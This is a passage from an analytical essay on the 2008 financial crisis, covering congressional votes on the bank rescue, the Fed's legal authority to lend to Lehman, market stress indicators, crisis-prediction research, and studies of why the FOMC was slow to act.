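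The Congressional Budget Office, which makes Congress's own forecasts, gave lawmakers little reason to act sooner. In its 2008 update, quoted by a former Federal Reserve governor in *Over the Cliff* (2024), the office was unsure whether the slow growth would count as a recession and expected unemployment to rise only from 5.4 percent in 2008 to 6.2 percent in 2009.

### Two votes in five days

The best evidence for Swagel's claim is how the House of Representatives voted after Lehman failed. Treasury negotiators agreed a bill with the leaders of both parties over the last weekend of September. On Monday 29 September, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy filing, the largest in American history, the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day, and shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. On Friday 3 October the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171. If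 members rejected the money when credit markets were frozen, it is hard to believe they would have approved it in April, when share prices were recovering.

The argument is good but has limits. The bill failed by 23 votes, so it would have passed if 12 opponents had switched their votes. The Treasury had given members nine days to consider a request that was at first three pages long. Swagel calls its brevity a communications mistake and accepts that the Treasury did not try hard enough to explain the plan to the public. All House members faced an election five weeks later, and voters had watched the government rescue Bear Stearns's creditors, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG. Although those rescues made the danger more believable, they also made it harder for members to vote for another.

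Friday's version of the bill differed from Monday's. It raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and included up to $150 billion of unrelated tax breaks. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, count 58 members who switched from no to yes and one who went the other way. Some of the 58 presumably switched because share prices fell, and others because of the additions to the bill.

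Congress did not knowingly vote to buy bank shares. Paulson had asked for money to buy assets, and Swagel says that Congress would never have approved a proposal to inject capital into banks. But under the law, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury could buy any financial instrument it judged necessary for stability, including bank shares. Ten days after the law passed, the Treasury presented the banks with a plan to invest $250 billion in them.

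### What Congress had already passed

Two earlier laws count against the claim that Congress would not act. The first was a stimulus, which the administration proposed in early January 2008 and the president signed in mid-February. The Treasury sent out nearly $100 billion in rebates. Democratic leaders wanted to show that they could govern, and the administration had agreed not to fight for the kind of tax cut it preferred. This is weak evidence about a bank rescue, since members like sending money to voters. But Treasury staff had reported one morning that a compromise could be weeks away, and the House leadership agreed to the details late that evening. The Treasury relied on the same staff's judgement of Congress that spring.

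The July law is closer to what the Treasury would later need. Paulson asked for it on Sunday 13 July, and it took effect on 30 July. It let the Treasury buy unlimited amounts of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's securities, including their shares, until the end of 2009, subject only to the national debt ceiling, which the same law raised from $9.8 trillion to $10.6 trillion. Paulson said the Treasury might never have to use this power, because its existence would reassure investors, but officials used it 39 days after the law took effect. So Congress did grant an enormous standby fund, which Swagel had thought unimaginable in April.

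July was therefore probably the best time for an earlier request to help the banks. The Treasury already had the April memo, and Congress was already writing a law about the mortgage crisis. But trouble at the two companies was visible by July, when their shares were collapsing, so the law fits Swagel's view that Congress acts on a crisis it can see. Investors had also long assumed that the government would back the two companies, and members could describe help for them as help for home buyers, which they could not have done for Citigroup.

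The House moved ahead of the administration on one of the four options in the April memo. On 8 May it voted by 266 to 154 for $300 billion of government guarantees on refinanced mortgages, although the White House had threatened a veto. The scheme became part of the July law. It relied on lenders volunteering to write down what borrowers owed them, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to cover the costs. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to help about 400,000 homeowners, and Swagel says the Treasury thought this "optimistic by 400,000". Few lenders took part. The House vote shows that members wanted to act on mortgages, but not that they were willing to spend public money on them.

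### Why members voted as they did

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi compared the House votes on the July and October laws with mortgage defaults in each district, the donations members received from the financial industry, and a standard score of how conservative each member's past votes were. They focus almost entirely on Republicans when describing the July vote, because only three Democrats voted against the bill. Republicans voted 45 for and 149 against.

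Republicans from districts with more mortgage defaults were more likely to vote for the bill. Those whose district's default rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between a district and the average, were 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The rise in defaults between 2005 and 2007 drove this, while the 2005 level made no difference. Defaults on credit cards and car loans had no effect after accounting for mortgage defaults. Members responded more strongly in closely contested districts, and they seem to have responded mainly to defaults among voters of their own party. A member who was one standard deviation more conservative was about 16 percentage points less likely to vote yes.

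The pattern was different in October, when almost three-quarters of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supported the bill. Mortgage defaults did not predict how members voted overall, but donations did. Members who had received one standard deviation more from the financial industry were about 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Mian and colleagues caution that firms may simply give to members who already agree with them, so they also looked at 24 members who were not running again and had no more campaigns to fund. Past donations made no difference for those members, which suggests that money had some influence on the others. Among members who had voted no on 29 September, those from districts with more defaults, or with more people working in finance, were more likely to change their vote.

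A bank fund proposed in April would have struggled in a House like this one. Members responded to harm their own voters had already suffered, and few voters had by then been hurt by banks short of capital. The fund's obvious supporters were financial firms and their employees. The study covers only actual votes, so it cannot settle what would have happened in the spring, but it supports Swagel's general view of Congress more firmly than his own recollections do.

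The Treasury does not appear to have explored a bill in the spring of 2008 that paired bank capital with relief for homeowners. Democrats had a majority in the House and were almost unanimous on mortgage relief in July, so such a bill might have passed the House with few Republican votes. It would still have needed to get through the Senate and past a president who was threatening to veto mortgage guarantees. Swagel says there was no public appetite for subsidizing borrowers who had bought homes they could not afford. But the Treasury had designed a subsidy to lower such borrowers' interest payments in October 2007, and the Obama administration introduced a refined version in March 2009.

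### What needed a vote and what did not

The claim about whether Congress would have acted sooner applies only to measures that needed its consent. Swagel usefully suggests that anyone who says the government should have forced a bank to do something ought to name the law that would have allowed it.

| Measure | New law needed in 2008? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buy bank assets or shares with public money | Yes | Congress gave the power on 3 October |
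| Force a bank to accept public capital | Yes | The October law did not give this power |
| Take over a failing securities firm | Yes | No agency had the power |
| Guarantee money market funds | No | The Treasury did so on 19 September |
| Guarantee banks' debts | No, if the whole system was at risk | The FDIC did so in the autumn |
| Limit dividends at commercial banks | No | Supervisors imposed no general halt |
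| Press firms to raise private capital | No | Paulson did, with mixed results |

Liang and Metrick (2018), in *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis*, list the exemption that let the FDIC guarantee more than insured deposits when the financial system was in danger. The two guarantees count against the view that nothing large was possible without Congress, because each committed large amounts of public money. But both relied on emergency powers, and officials could hardly have claimed such an emergency in the quiet months of April and May.

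Dividends are a harder case for the officials, since supervisors could have limited them at the large commercial banks long before September. When the Treasury put public capital into banks that October, it let them keep paying dividends at the existing rate. Jester and colleagues explain that a ban would have discouraged banks from accepting the money, which the Treasury could not force them to take. That reason did not apply earlier in the year, before the Treasury had offered banks any capital.

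Paulson had been pressing banks to raise capital since 2007. Financial firms raised more than $83 billion of equity in the second half of that year, over 20 percent more than in the same months of 2006. But when he approached chief executives privately, most resisted. They did not want to dilute their shareholders or look weak, and they had seen executives at banks that raised money lose their jobs.

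Private capital is much easier to raise while a bank is still clearly solvent. *Lowering the Cost of Bank Recapitalization* (2009) points out that new equity in an insolvent bank helps the creditors first. If a bank has assets of 93 and debts of 95, an investor who puts in 5 brings the assets to 98 and leaves equity of only 3. The other 2 goes to making the creditors whole, so no sensible investor would pay. If the assets are worth 97, the same 5 gives equity of 7, and the investor and existing owners can find a price that suits them both. Every month of falling house prices moved banks closer to insolvency. Once they were insolvent, only the government would invest, and it needed a law to do so.

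In September 2008 the Federal Reserve got Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to raise capital without a new law. Both firms wanted to become bank holding companies, which would give them permanent access to the Federal Reserve's loans, and they had to show that they had enough capital. Goldman raised $5 billion from the investor Warren Buffett and another $5 billion from the public, and Morgan Stanley secured about $9 billion from a Japanese bank, all during some of the worst weeks of the crisis. The firms were frightened by then, which must have made them more willing than they would have been in May, when the Federal Reserve set no such condition for its loans.

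The Treasury could also have prepared without a vote in Congress. When it got its money in October, advisers told it that even test auctions to buy a few hundred million dollars of assets would have to wait until December. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price. Buying assets had been Paulson's preferred option since the spring, and his staff could have designed the auctions over the summer, or found out then that they would be too slow.

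### Whether the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman

Rescuing Lehman did not depend on Congress. Section 13(3), the power the Federal Reserve had used for Bear Stearns, required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. Bernanke has repeatedly said that Lehman could not meet that test. In 2009 he said its collateral "fell well short" of what a large enough loan required. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law", and he repeated the point about collateral in his memoirs. Timothy Geithner has taken the same position.

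Ball disputes this with Lehman's own accounts. At the end of August the firm reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion. Other financial institutions thought it had overvalued its real estate and similar investments by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would leave its equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. The law did not require a borrower to be solvent, however, so Ball looks at how much cash Lehman needed and what it could pledge as collateral.

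In his worst case, every creditor who could demand repayment does so at once. Lehman owed roughly $570 billion, but $115 billion of that was unsecured long-term debt that nobody could call in for at least a year, so it would have needed $455 billion. It could have pledged assets worth about $570 billion, enough to cover the loan unless they turned out to be worth a fifth less. More realistically, he estimates that $88 billion would have kept the firm going for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted. Those assets could have lost almost a third of their value before the Federal Reserve lost anything.

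The Federal Reserve lent $20 billion to $28 billion to Lehman's New York brokerage between 15 and 18 September, after the parent company had failed. It refused to lend to Lehman's London brokerage, although a week later it began lending to those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. It also limited the New York firm's collateral to assets the firm had owned on Friday 12 September, so Lehman could not gather collateral from its other companies.

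Bernanke's reply relies on advice from the New York Fed. He told the inquiry commission that the New York Fed had analysed Lehman's finances and reported that the demands for cash were much greater than the available collateral. The commission wrote to ask for the analysis and for the size of the gap in dollars, and Ball reports that Bernanke did not answer those questions. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's lawyer, testified that the bank had never seriously considered a loan to Lehman's parent company. When Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, on 23 September, he said investors had had time to protect themselves and did not mention collateral. He first gave the legal explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September.

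Ball argues persuasively that the law did not decide the matter, because officials who believed they could not legally lend would probably have discussed it that weekend, and he finds no record that they did. His case about what a loan would have achieved is weaker. He calls the $88 billion figure speculative, and it assumes that a firm which had just lost its lenders would not lose many more of its customers. His worst case also treats the whole group's assets as a single pool, when they belonged to many companies in several countries. Swagel thinks that a loan would not have saved Lehman and would have shifted losses onto its other creditors, but he accepts that the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent and that this might have allowed time for a more orderly end, which would have been a considerable benefit.

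Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision to let Lehman fail, although the legal authority belonged to the Federal Reserve, and that criticism of the earlier rescues influenced him. "I can't be Mr. Bailout," Paulson said. If Ball is right, hostility to rescues delayed action even where no vote in Congress was needed. Ball also finds that neither Paulson nor the Federal Reserve foresaw how much damage the bankruptcy would do, which makes it unlikely that they let Lehman fail in order to frighten Congress.

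## What the market stress indicators showed at the time

In the months before Lehman failed, several market indicators reflected how worried investors and lenders were. The main ones were an index of subprime bonds, the LIBOR–OIS spread, the amount of asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) outstanding, the price of insuring bank debt, and repo haircuts. All of them worsened well before September 2008, but some eased in the spring, and officials could see only some of them.

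### How each indicator works

Dealer banks launched the ABX index in January 2006. It tracks the cost of insuring twenty subprime mortgage bonds, with separate versions for each credit rating and a new set of bonds every six months. Subprime bonds had no public market before then, so the ABX gave outsiders their first regular look at what traders thought the bonds were worth. *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2009) follows the version for BBB bonds, a risky layer, in basis points a year. Insuring $10 million of bonds costs $153,000 a year at 153 basis points and $6.7 million a year at 6,721, which only someone who expects to lose most of the money soon would pay. During the panic the index moved far from the bonds' own prices, so its later readings are a rough measure of expected losses.

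At 11 each morning in London, a panel of banks reported the rate at which they thought they could borrow without collateral. The British Bankers' Association discarded the highest and lowest answers and published the average of the rest at noon as LIBOR. An overnight index swap (OIS) lets a bank fix the cost of borrowing overnight for three months. A bank can lend $10 million for three months, borrow the money afresh each night and use the swap to remove the risk that overnight rates rise. If the LIBOR-OIS spread is 96 basis points, the bank earns $24,000. Banks normally compete for such profits until the gap nearly closes, which is why the spread stayed below about 10 basis points before August 2007. When the spread stays wide, banks are turning the profit down, partly because they fear default. That fear explains about 44 percent of the spread's movement, according to the San Francisco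 Fed (2009).

The amount of asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) outstanding is easier to interpret, because it falls when investors refuse to renew their loans. As with Lehman, the price of insuring a bank's debt implies a chance of failure. For Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, the price was about 35 basis points in the first half of 2007, and the median in 2008 was 439. If creditors recover 40 percent, those prices imply a chance of failure of about 0.6 percent a year and about 7 percent a year.

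Gorton and Metrick built their haircut index from one dealer bank's records of its repo trades with other dealers. They averaged the haircuts on nine kinds of collateral, leaving out Treasury securities, and assigned a 100 percent haircut to any kind that lenders refused altogether.

### The readings at five dates

The table gives the reading for each date, or the nearest available figure with its date or period in brackets. The ABX, insurance and haircut figures come from Gorton and Metrick. The LIBOR–OIS figures come from them and from Sengupta and Tam's *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator* (2008). The ABCP figures are calculated from the totals Covitz and colleagues report for 2007.

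| Indicator | January 2007 | Mid-August 2007 | Mid-March 2008 | July 2008 | October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABX, BBB bonds (basis points) | 153 | 1,738 (end of July) | 3,812 (1 January) | 6,721 (30 June) | About 9,000 (end of December) |
| LIBOR–OIS spread (basis points) | 8 | 40 (9 August) | 83 (17 March) | 30 to 90 (range, January to June) | 365 (10 October) |
| ABCP outstanding | Almost $1.2 trillion (mid-2007) | About $1 trillion (end of August) | About $850 billion (December 2007) | – | – |
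| Insuring Washington Mutual's debt (basis points) | 35 (average, first half of 2007) | 189 (average, second half of 2007) | 439 (median, 2008) | 439 (median, 2008) | 4,352 (highest of 2008) |
| Repo haircut index | 0% | 3.9% (average, second half of 2007) | 27.2% (average, 2008) | 27.2% (average, 2008) | Almost 50% (peak, late 2008) |

Some of these numbers are inexact. Gorton and Metrick put the ABX at 669 at the end of June 2007, but the highest figure for that half-year in their summary statistics is 552. They write that the LIBOR–OIS spread first passed 100 on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, but Sengupta and Tam put it at 108 on 6 December 2007. The direction and rough size of the changes are not in doubt.

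### What officials could look up

Anyone with a market data service could follow the ABX, the LIBOR–OIS spread and the price of insuring a large bank's debt every day, and the Federal Reserve published ABCP totals every week. Bernanke was describing this kind of evidence when he told senators in July 2007 that traded indices gave some idea of what subprime securities were worth. That month the BBB index rose from 669 to 1,738.

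There were no official statistics on the whole repo market, and each dealer knew only the terms of its own trades, including the haircuts. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick (2010) say their data came from a large, well-known institution that wished to remain anonymous, and that they cannot call the data representative.

The private figures would have been useful because they show which securities had lost lenders' trust. In the first half of 2007 the dealer's haircuts were zero on every kind of collateral in the index. In the second half they averaged 7.7 percent on subprime and other securities without a public price, 0.9 percent on highly rated bonds backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans, and zero on corporate bonds. In 2008 those averages rose to 68, 9.5 and 0.9 percent. The New York Fed could have asked any large dealer for the same figures in the autumn of 2007, long before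 one of its supervisors told the FOMC that it had no hard numbers on the run on Bear Stearns. Gorton and Metrick finished their first draft in January 2009, four months after Lehman failed, so collecting the data need not have taken long.

The index average is much weaker evidence about the repo market as a whole. It gives all nine kinds of collateral equal weight because nobody knew how much borrowing each kind supported. Three of the nine, securities such as CDOs that lenders came to distrust most, had haircuts averaging about 60 percent in 2008. Without them, the 2008 average falls from 27.2 percent to about 11 percent. If those three supported 5 percent of the borrowing, the average weighted by borrowing would be about 13 percent.

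The size of the repo market is also uncertain. Gorton and Metrick give an example in which a 20 percent haircut leaves borrowers $2 trillion short, but it assumes a $10 trillion market, a figure that rests partly on traders' guesses. Copeland and Martin (2012) point out in *The Odd Behavior of Repo Haircuts during the Financial Crisis* that haircuts stayed stable in the tri-party repo market. ICMA, a trade association whose members have an interest in repo, calls the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model fundamentally flawed. The haircuts are therefore good evidence that dealers distrusted particular securities, but not of how much money the whole system lost.

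The Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and St. Louis have each combined market prices into a single index of financial stress. Both indices reach very high levels in 2008, but economists built them after the crisis. Someone who already knows which prices moved in 2008 will tend to choose those prices, so the indices fit the crisis partly because of hindsight. An official in 2007 could not have seen even a chart that uses only data from that year, because no one had yet chosen which prices to include.

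### Which indicator moved first

The ABX began to rise at the end of January 2007 and reached 552 by 1 March, almost four times its level at the start of the year. The LIBOR–OIS spread stayed at about 8 basis points until late July, edged up to 13 on 26 July and jumped to 40 on 9 August. The ABX therefore signalled trouble in subprime mortgages about six months before the LIBOR–OIS spread jumped.

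Market indicators gave much less warning of a banking crisis than of subprime mortgage losses. In the first half of 2007, prices outside the subprime market were consistent with officials' statements that the losses were contained. AAA bonds backed by credit card debt paid about 3 basis points less than LIBOR, which implies that investors thought them at least as safe as a loan to a large bank. The bonds paid an average of 25 basis points more than LIBOR in the second half of the year, and 185 more in 2008.

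Gorton and Metrick tested whether the ABX or the LIBOR–OIS spread better tracked the crisis as it reached assets unrelated to subprime loans. They took 392 series, mostly bond yields and the cost of insuring companies' debt, and calculated each one's weekly percentage change between January 2007 and January 2009. They then estimated how closely these changes followed changes in the ABX and the LIBOR–OIS spread in the same week and the previous three, after allowing for movements in interest rates and share prices. Of the series unrelated to subprime loans, 117 of the 176 American ones and 45 of the 59 foreign ones rose and fell with the LIBOR–OIS spread. Changes in the ABX predicted changes in these series no better than noise.

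This supports using the spread between banks to judge whether trouble is reaching the wider system. Subprime losses may still have been important, because a test of weekly changes would miss a cause that builds up for months before lenders react all at once. Gorton and Metrick suggest that lenders slowly became aware of the subprime risks until, in August 2007, enough of them were afraid that a run began. They call the reason it began that month "perhaps unknowable".

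In the spring of 2007 the ABX showed that someone was going to lose a lot of money, but no market price showed who.

### The easing of 2008

By June 2008 Dudley was telling the FOMC that markets had become more resilient. The LIBOR–OIS spread partly supports this view. It had jumped by 19 basis points to 83 on the first trading day after the sale of Bear Stearns, but it narrowed in the following months and was steady through the summer.

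If officials had treated 100 basis points as the warning level, the spread would have reached it in December 2007, stayed below it when Bear Stearns collapsed, and not reached it again until the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. A warning level of 20 basis points would have been passed on 9 August 2007, and the spread would still have been above it thirteen months later. That would have been useful evidence that the problem had not gone away, but officials could not have used it to work out which week to prepare for. The spread began to rise again only in early September 2008.

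The ABX never eased. It rose from 3,812 to 6,721 in the first half of 2008, including all the months that Dudley and others found encouraging. The price of insuring MBIA, a company that guaranteed bonds, also stayed high. It did not fall below 370 basis points in 2008, after averaging 24 in the first half of 2007.

Countrywide and Washington Mutual, which had both lent heavily to subprime borrowers, show why some prices fell while others did not. Insuring Countrywide's debt cost an average of 445 basis points in the second half of 2007 and as little as 96 in 2008. Washington Mutual's average rose from 189 to 815. Countrywide's home loans had probably not improved, but Bank of America was buying the company, so anyone who insured its debt was now relying on a stronger bank.

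The Federal Reserve's lending after March had a similar effect on short-term funding markets, so the LIBOR–OIS spread was a poor guide to the banks' losses while officials were deciding whether to prepare a rescue. Prices that no rescuer was supporting, such as the ABX and the cost of insuring against an MBIA default, were a better guide, and both pointed to further losses.

### August 2007 and the scare of 1998

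In 1998, after Russia defaulted and Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times and no banking crisis followed. An official in August 2007 would have wanted to know whether the indicators looked different from those in 1998.

Most of the indicators had no earlier episode for comparison. The ABX began in 2006, and Gorton and Metrick's haircut records begin in 2007. The LIBOR–OIS figures that Taylor and Williams use go back only to December 2001. The spread set a record when it reached 40 basis points on 9 August 2007, but the data covered less than six years and included no comparable scare.

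The strain lasted longer in 2007 than in 1998. Russia defaulted in August 1998, and markets were recovering by the time the Federal Reserve made its third rate cut that November. In 2007 the spread reached a new high on 6 December, four months after the freeze, even though the Federal Reserve had cut rates twice and central banks had lent heavily. By then officials had good reason to drop the comparison with 1998. They could not have done so in August, because the first weeks of a brief scare look much like the start of a crisis.

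The rate cuts and the rescue of the hedge fund may have prevented a crisis in 1998, so the warning that year was not necessarily a false alarm. If the Federal Reserve's actions did work, that is a reason to act early, but the same actions might not be enough when the losses are larger and nobody knows who holds them.

### How predictable crises are

The three American officials at the centre of the crisis have all said that such events are largely unpredictable. Geithner wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested this view on 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It looked for booms in which borrowing and asset prices had both grown quickly over the previous three years. A country counts as having a household boom if, over that period, household debt rose by more than 7.6 percentage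 points of national output (the top fifth of the sample) and house prices rose by more than about 13 percent after inflation (the top third). The test for a business boom applies the same rankings to business debt and share prices.

By one definition, a financial crisis begins in the year when a country's bank shares fall more than 30 percent from their peak and many banks fail, or when lenders withdraw short-term money in a panic. Such crises begin in about 4 percent of years, and the risk is much higher after a boom.

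| Situation | Chance of a crisis within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither credit nor asset prices growing fast | – | About 7% |
| Business boom | 13% | 45% |
| Household boom | 14% | 37% |
| Either kind of boom | – | About 40% |

Rapid credit growth is a much weaker signal without rising asset prices. When Greenwood and colleagues used credit growth alone to predict crises, a typical increase raised the chance of a crisis within five years by only about 3 percentage points.

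The United States met the test for a household boom in every year from 2002 to 2006. After also accounting for the number of other countries in a boom, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006.

This method could have the same fault as the stress indices, since its designers knew about 2008. But the results held when Greenwood and colleagues ended the data before 2008, and also held when they set the thresholds using only the figures available at each date. Officials did not have this study in 2006, but they could have read a 2002 paper by the economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, which found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries.

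The boom test also separates 2007 from 1998 better than the market indicators could. The United States first met the household test in 2002, so the 2007 scare followed a household boom, unlike the one in 1998. To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose a funding scare occurs before 90 percent of crises and in 15 percent of three-year periods that end without a crisis.

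| | After normal times | After a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year periods | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Periods with a crisis | 70 | 400 |
| Scares followed by a crisis | 63 | 360 |
| Scares followed by no crisis | 140 | 90 |
| Chance that a scare leads to a crisis | 31% | 80% |

The scare is the same in both columns, so an official who looked only at the LIBOR–OIS spread would treat the two cases alike. The column for normal times probably makes 1998 look better than it should, because share prices had risen quickly in the years before.

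### What the odds mean for false alarms

A 40 percent chance means that about six in ten booms that set off the warning are not followed by a crisis within three years. Over a single year, about six in seven are not. In the United States, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false by the three-year standard, because the crisis began in 2007. Someone who acted on the first warning would have spent five years explaining why nothing had happened. The signal was last on in 2006, before money markets froze, so officials had to remember it.

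The test also misses 36 percent of the crises in the sample, which arrived without a boom of either kind in the previous three years. Greenwood and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but miss more crises. They conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if the cost of false alarms is extremely, perhaps implausibly, high relative to that of missed crises.

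Whether a warning justifies action depends on what officials would do in response. Suppose a crisis costs 100 and that making banks hold more capital beforehand would reduce the cost by a quarter. If the chance of a crisis after a boom is 40 percent, the policy saves 10 on average (40 percent of 25), so it is worth adopting if it costs less than that. In normal times it saves less than 2. Stopping dividends or raising capital requirements could plausibly pass this test after a boom, because most of the cost falls on shareholders and officials can reverse the measure later. A request to Congress for $500 billion would be much harder to justify on a warning that is wrong more often than right, especially if a refusal might itself start a panic.

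An official might ignore a warning that was worth heeding. Someone who made banks hold more capital after each of ten booms would look mistaken about six times. After the other four, a crisis would probably still come, though a milder one. The public would see the lost dividends and tighter lending, but not the losses that the extra capital had prevented.

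## Competing explanations for the delay

The table dates six of the cases. The numbers in brackets are days since the sign became visible.

| Case | Sign visible | Officials acknowledged it | First measure | Later measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime losses | 20 March 2007, charts of delinquencies at an FOMC meeting | Mid-October 2007 (about 209) | Guidance on new loans, June 2007 (73 to 102) | Housing law, 30 July 2008 (498) |
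| Banks short of cash | 9 August 2007, money markets freeze | 10 August 2007 (1) | Extra overnight lending, 9 August 2007 (0) | TAF, 12 December 2007 (125) |
| Northern Rock | 13 August 2007, warning to its supervisor | 14 August 2007 (1) | Emergency loan, 14 September 2007 (32) | Public ownership, 22 February 2008 (193) |
| Banks short of capital | 9 August 2007, money markets freeze | By 11 December 2007, some FOMC members (124) | Request to Congress, 20 September 2008 (408) | Plan to buy bank shares, 14 October 2008 (432) |
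| Runs on securities firms | 10 March 2008, rumours about Bear Stearns | 13 March 2008 (3) | Loan to Bear Stearns, 14 March 2008 (4) | Wider collateral for dealers, 14 September 2008 (188) |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | By 13 July 2008, falling shares | 13 July 2008 (0) | Power to invest in them, 30 July 2008 (17) | Takeover, 7 September 2008 (56) |

Warning signs are easier to date in hindsight. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee March 20-21, 2007 Presentation Materials* includes charts showing delinquencies rising faster on adjustable-rate subprime loans than on fixed-rate ones, but nobody at the meeting had reason to think the date was significant. The freeze also indicated a shortage of cash more clearly than a shortage of capital.

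The Treasury's request reached Congress 408 days after the money markets froze. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of December 11, 2007* records that Bernanke opened the meeting by listing the reservations members had raised the week before about the planned TAF. One was that capital, "perhaps more than liquidity", was now the issue, and he called the points well taken. So some members had seen the problem within 124 days of the freeze, and the government took another 284 days to ask for money to deal with it.

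### Officials misread the events

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) argue in *Seeing Like the Fed* that the FOMC had the facts but could not connect them. Its members thought in macroeconomic terms, which made it hard for them to link foreclosures, mortgage-backed bonds and the threat to the wider economy. They also often interpreted uncomfortable facts favorably, a tendency sociologists call positive asymmetry. If this is right, more data would not have helped much, because members would have misinterpreted it too.

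Their working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, applied topic models to the transcripts of meetings from 2000 to 2008. A topic model groups words by how often they appear in the same passages, without using their meanings. If "foreclosure" and "delinquency" often appear together, the model puts them in one topic and estimates how much of each passage belongs to that topic. Macroeconomic topics dominated the whole period, and the separate parts of the crisis stayed in separate topics. A close reading of the transcripts supported this.

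But the method measures only what people talked about at FOMC meetings. The committee meets to set an interest rate, so macroeconomics would dominate its transcripts even if every member understood repo perfectly. The agenda might also separate talk of markets from talk of the economy, since staff brief members on markets before the members discuss the economy.

Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, counted words in every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, while subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps rarely came up before 2007. Golub and colleagues then used the transcripts and other Fed documents to weigh four hypotheses.

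They found no evidence that banks had captured the Fed through bribes or job offers, though they admitted that public documents would be unlikely to record either. They thought free-market ideology mattered, but in a subtler form than critics suggest. Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, accepted that bubbles happen and that investors can misjudge risk, but he and Bernanke both thought it safer to clean up after a bubble than to burst it. Economic models mattered indirectly. The staff's forecasting model left out most of the financial system, and in September 2007 the research director admitted that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models". But the members seldom cited theories, and none of them mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, a favourite target of critics, between 1996 and 2007.

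Golub and colleagues argue that the Fed's routines played a crucial role in the delay. FOMC members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worry raised by one person rarely got an answer. In September 2005 the governor Susan Bies asked pertinent questions about the new markets in mortgage securities, and Greenspan then asked, "shall we break for coffee?" Over 60 percent of members' references to the staff forecast between 2005 and 2007 supported it, and 3 of the 51 pages in its January 2006 summary covered finance. Staff from the Fed's bank supervision division attended only a handful of meetings between 1996 and 2007. Golub and colleagues' count looks slightly low, because two of the division's deputy directors joined part of the meeting of 18 September 2007, but supervisors did rarely attend. In March 2008 Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed was still suggesting that they come to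 FOMC meetings.

This study explains why officials were unprepared in August 2007 better than it explains what they did next, because its transcripts stop that December. The same team's summary on VoxEU extends the word count to 2008 and finds that mentions of CDOs and credit default swaps fell that year, while losses on them were still growing. Golub and colleagues think the committee had turned from diagnosing the crisis to containing it. Word counts are a poor measure of understanding, though, because they don't separate opposing views. Bruegel's *Blogs review* reports a count by the journalist Matthew O'Brien, who found 322 mentions of inflation at the August 2008 meeting and 19 of systemic risks or crises. The inflation count includes mentions by Janet Yellen, who argued that inflation was not the danger, and by Richard Fisher, who argued that it was.

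Mitchel Abolafia's book *Stewards of the Market* (2020) traces how the committee's members came to understand what was happening. Abolafia, a professor at the University at Albany, worked from the transcripts of August 2007 to December 2008, partly with automated text analysis. According to the university's summary of the book, conflicting theories of self-correcting markets contributed to the committee's doubts and decisions. On this account, the members failed at first, then learned and improvised, but too slowly for the crisis.

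Rosenblum (2021), who sat in those meetings, largely agrees in *Mitchel Y. Abolafia*, a review of the book. He says the staff had divided the economy into separate compartments and that contagion between firms was outside orthodox thinking, and he admits to his own "sluggish learning". He also explains why the transcripts are an incomplete record. The Fed removes some confidential material before publishing them. The Board of Governors, not the FOMC, had the power to rescue a firm, so the committee did not debate rescues as its own decisions. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson made the main choices over the Lehman weekend outside the committee's meetings. On 16 September Rosenblum spent the meeting wondering why Geithner, the committee's vice chairman, was absent.

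Officials who misread the crisis had been warned about a different one, the historian Adam Tooze argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*. Since the early 2000s, influential macroeconomists had worried that China and other Asian countries, which had lent trillions to the United States, would suddenly sell their dollar assets, causing the dollar to fall and American interest rates to rise. China did not sell, and in the panic investors everywhere wanted Treasury securities.

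Economists looked at trade balances between countries, which didn't show what the banks were doing. For example, if American investors lend $500 billion to European banks, and those banks use it to buy American mortgage bonds, the net flow between the two continents is zero. But the European banks now owe $500 billion in dollars, perhaps due within weeks, while the bonds they hold last for years. Tooze allows that the warnings about China may have worked, since they made officials manage that risk closely, but he finds that the same economists overlooked the balance sheets of the largest banks.

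### Officials held back on principle

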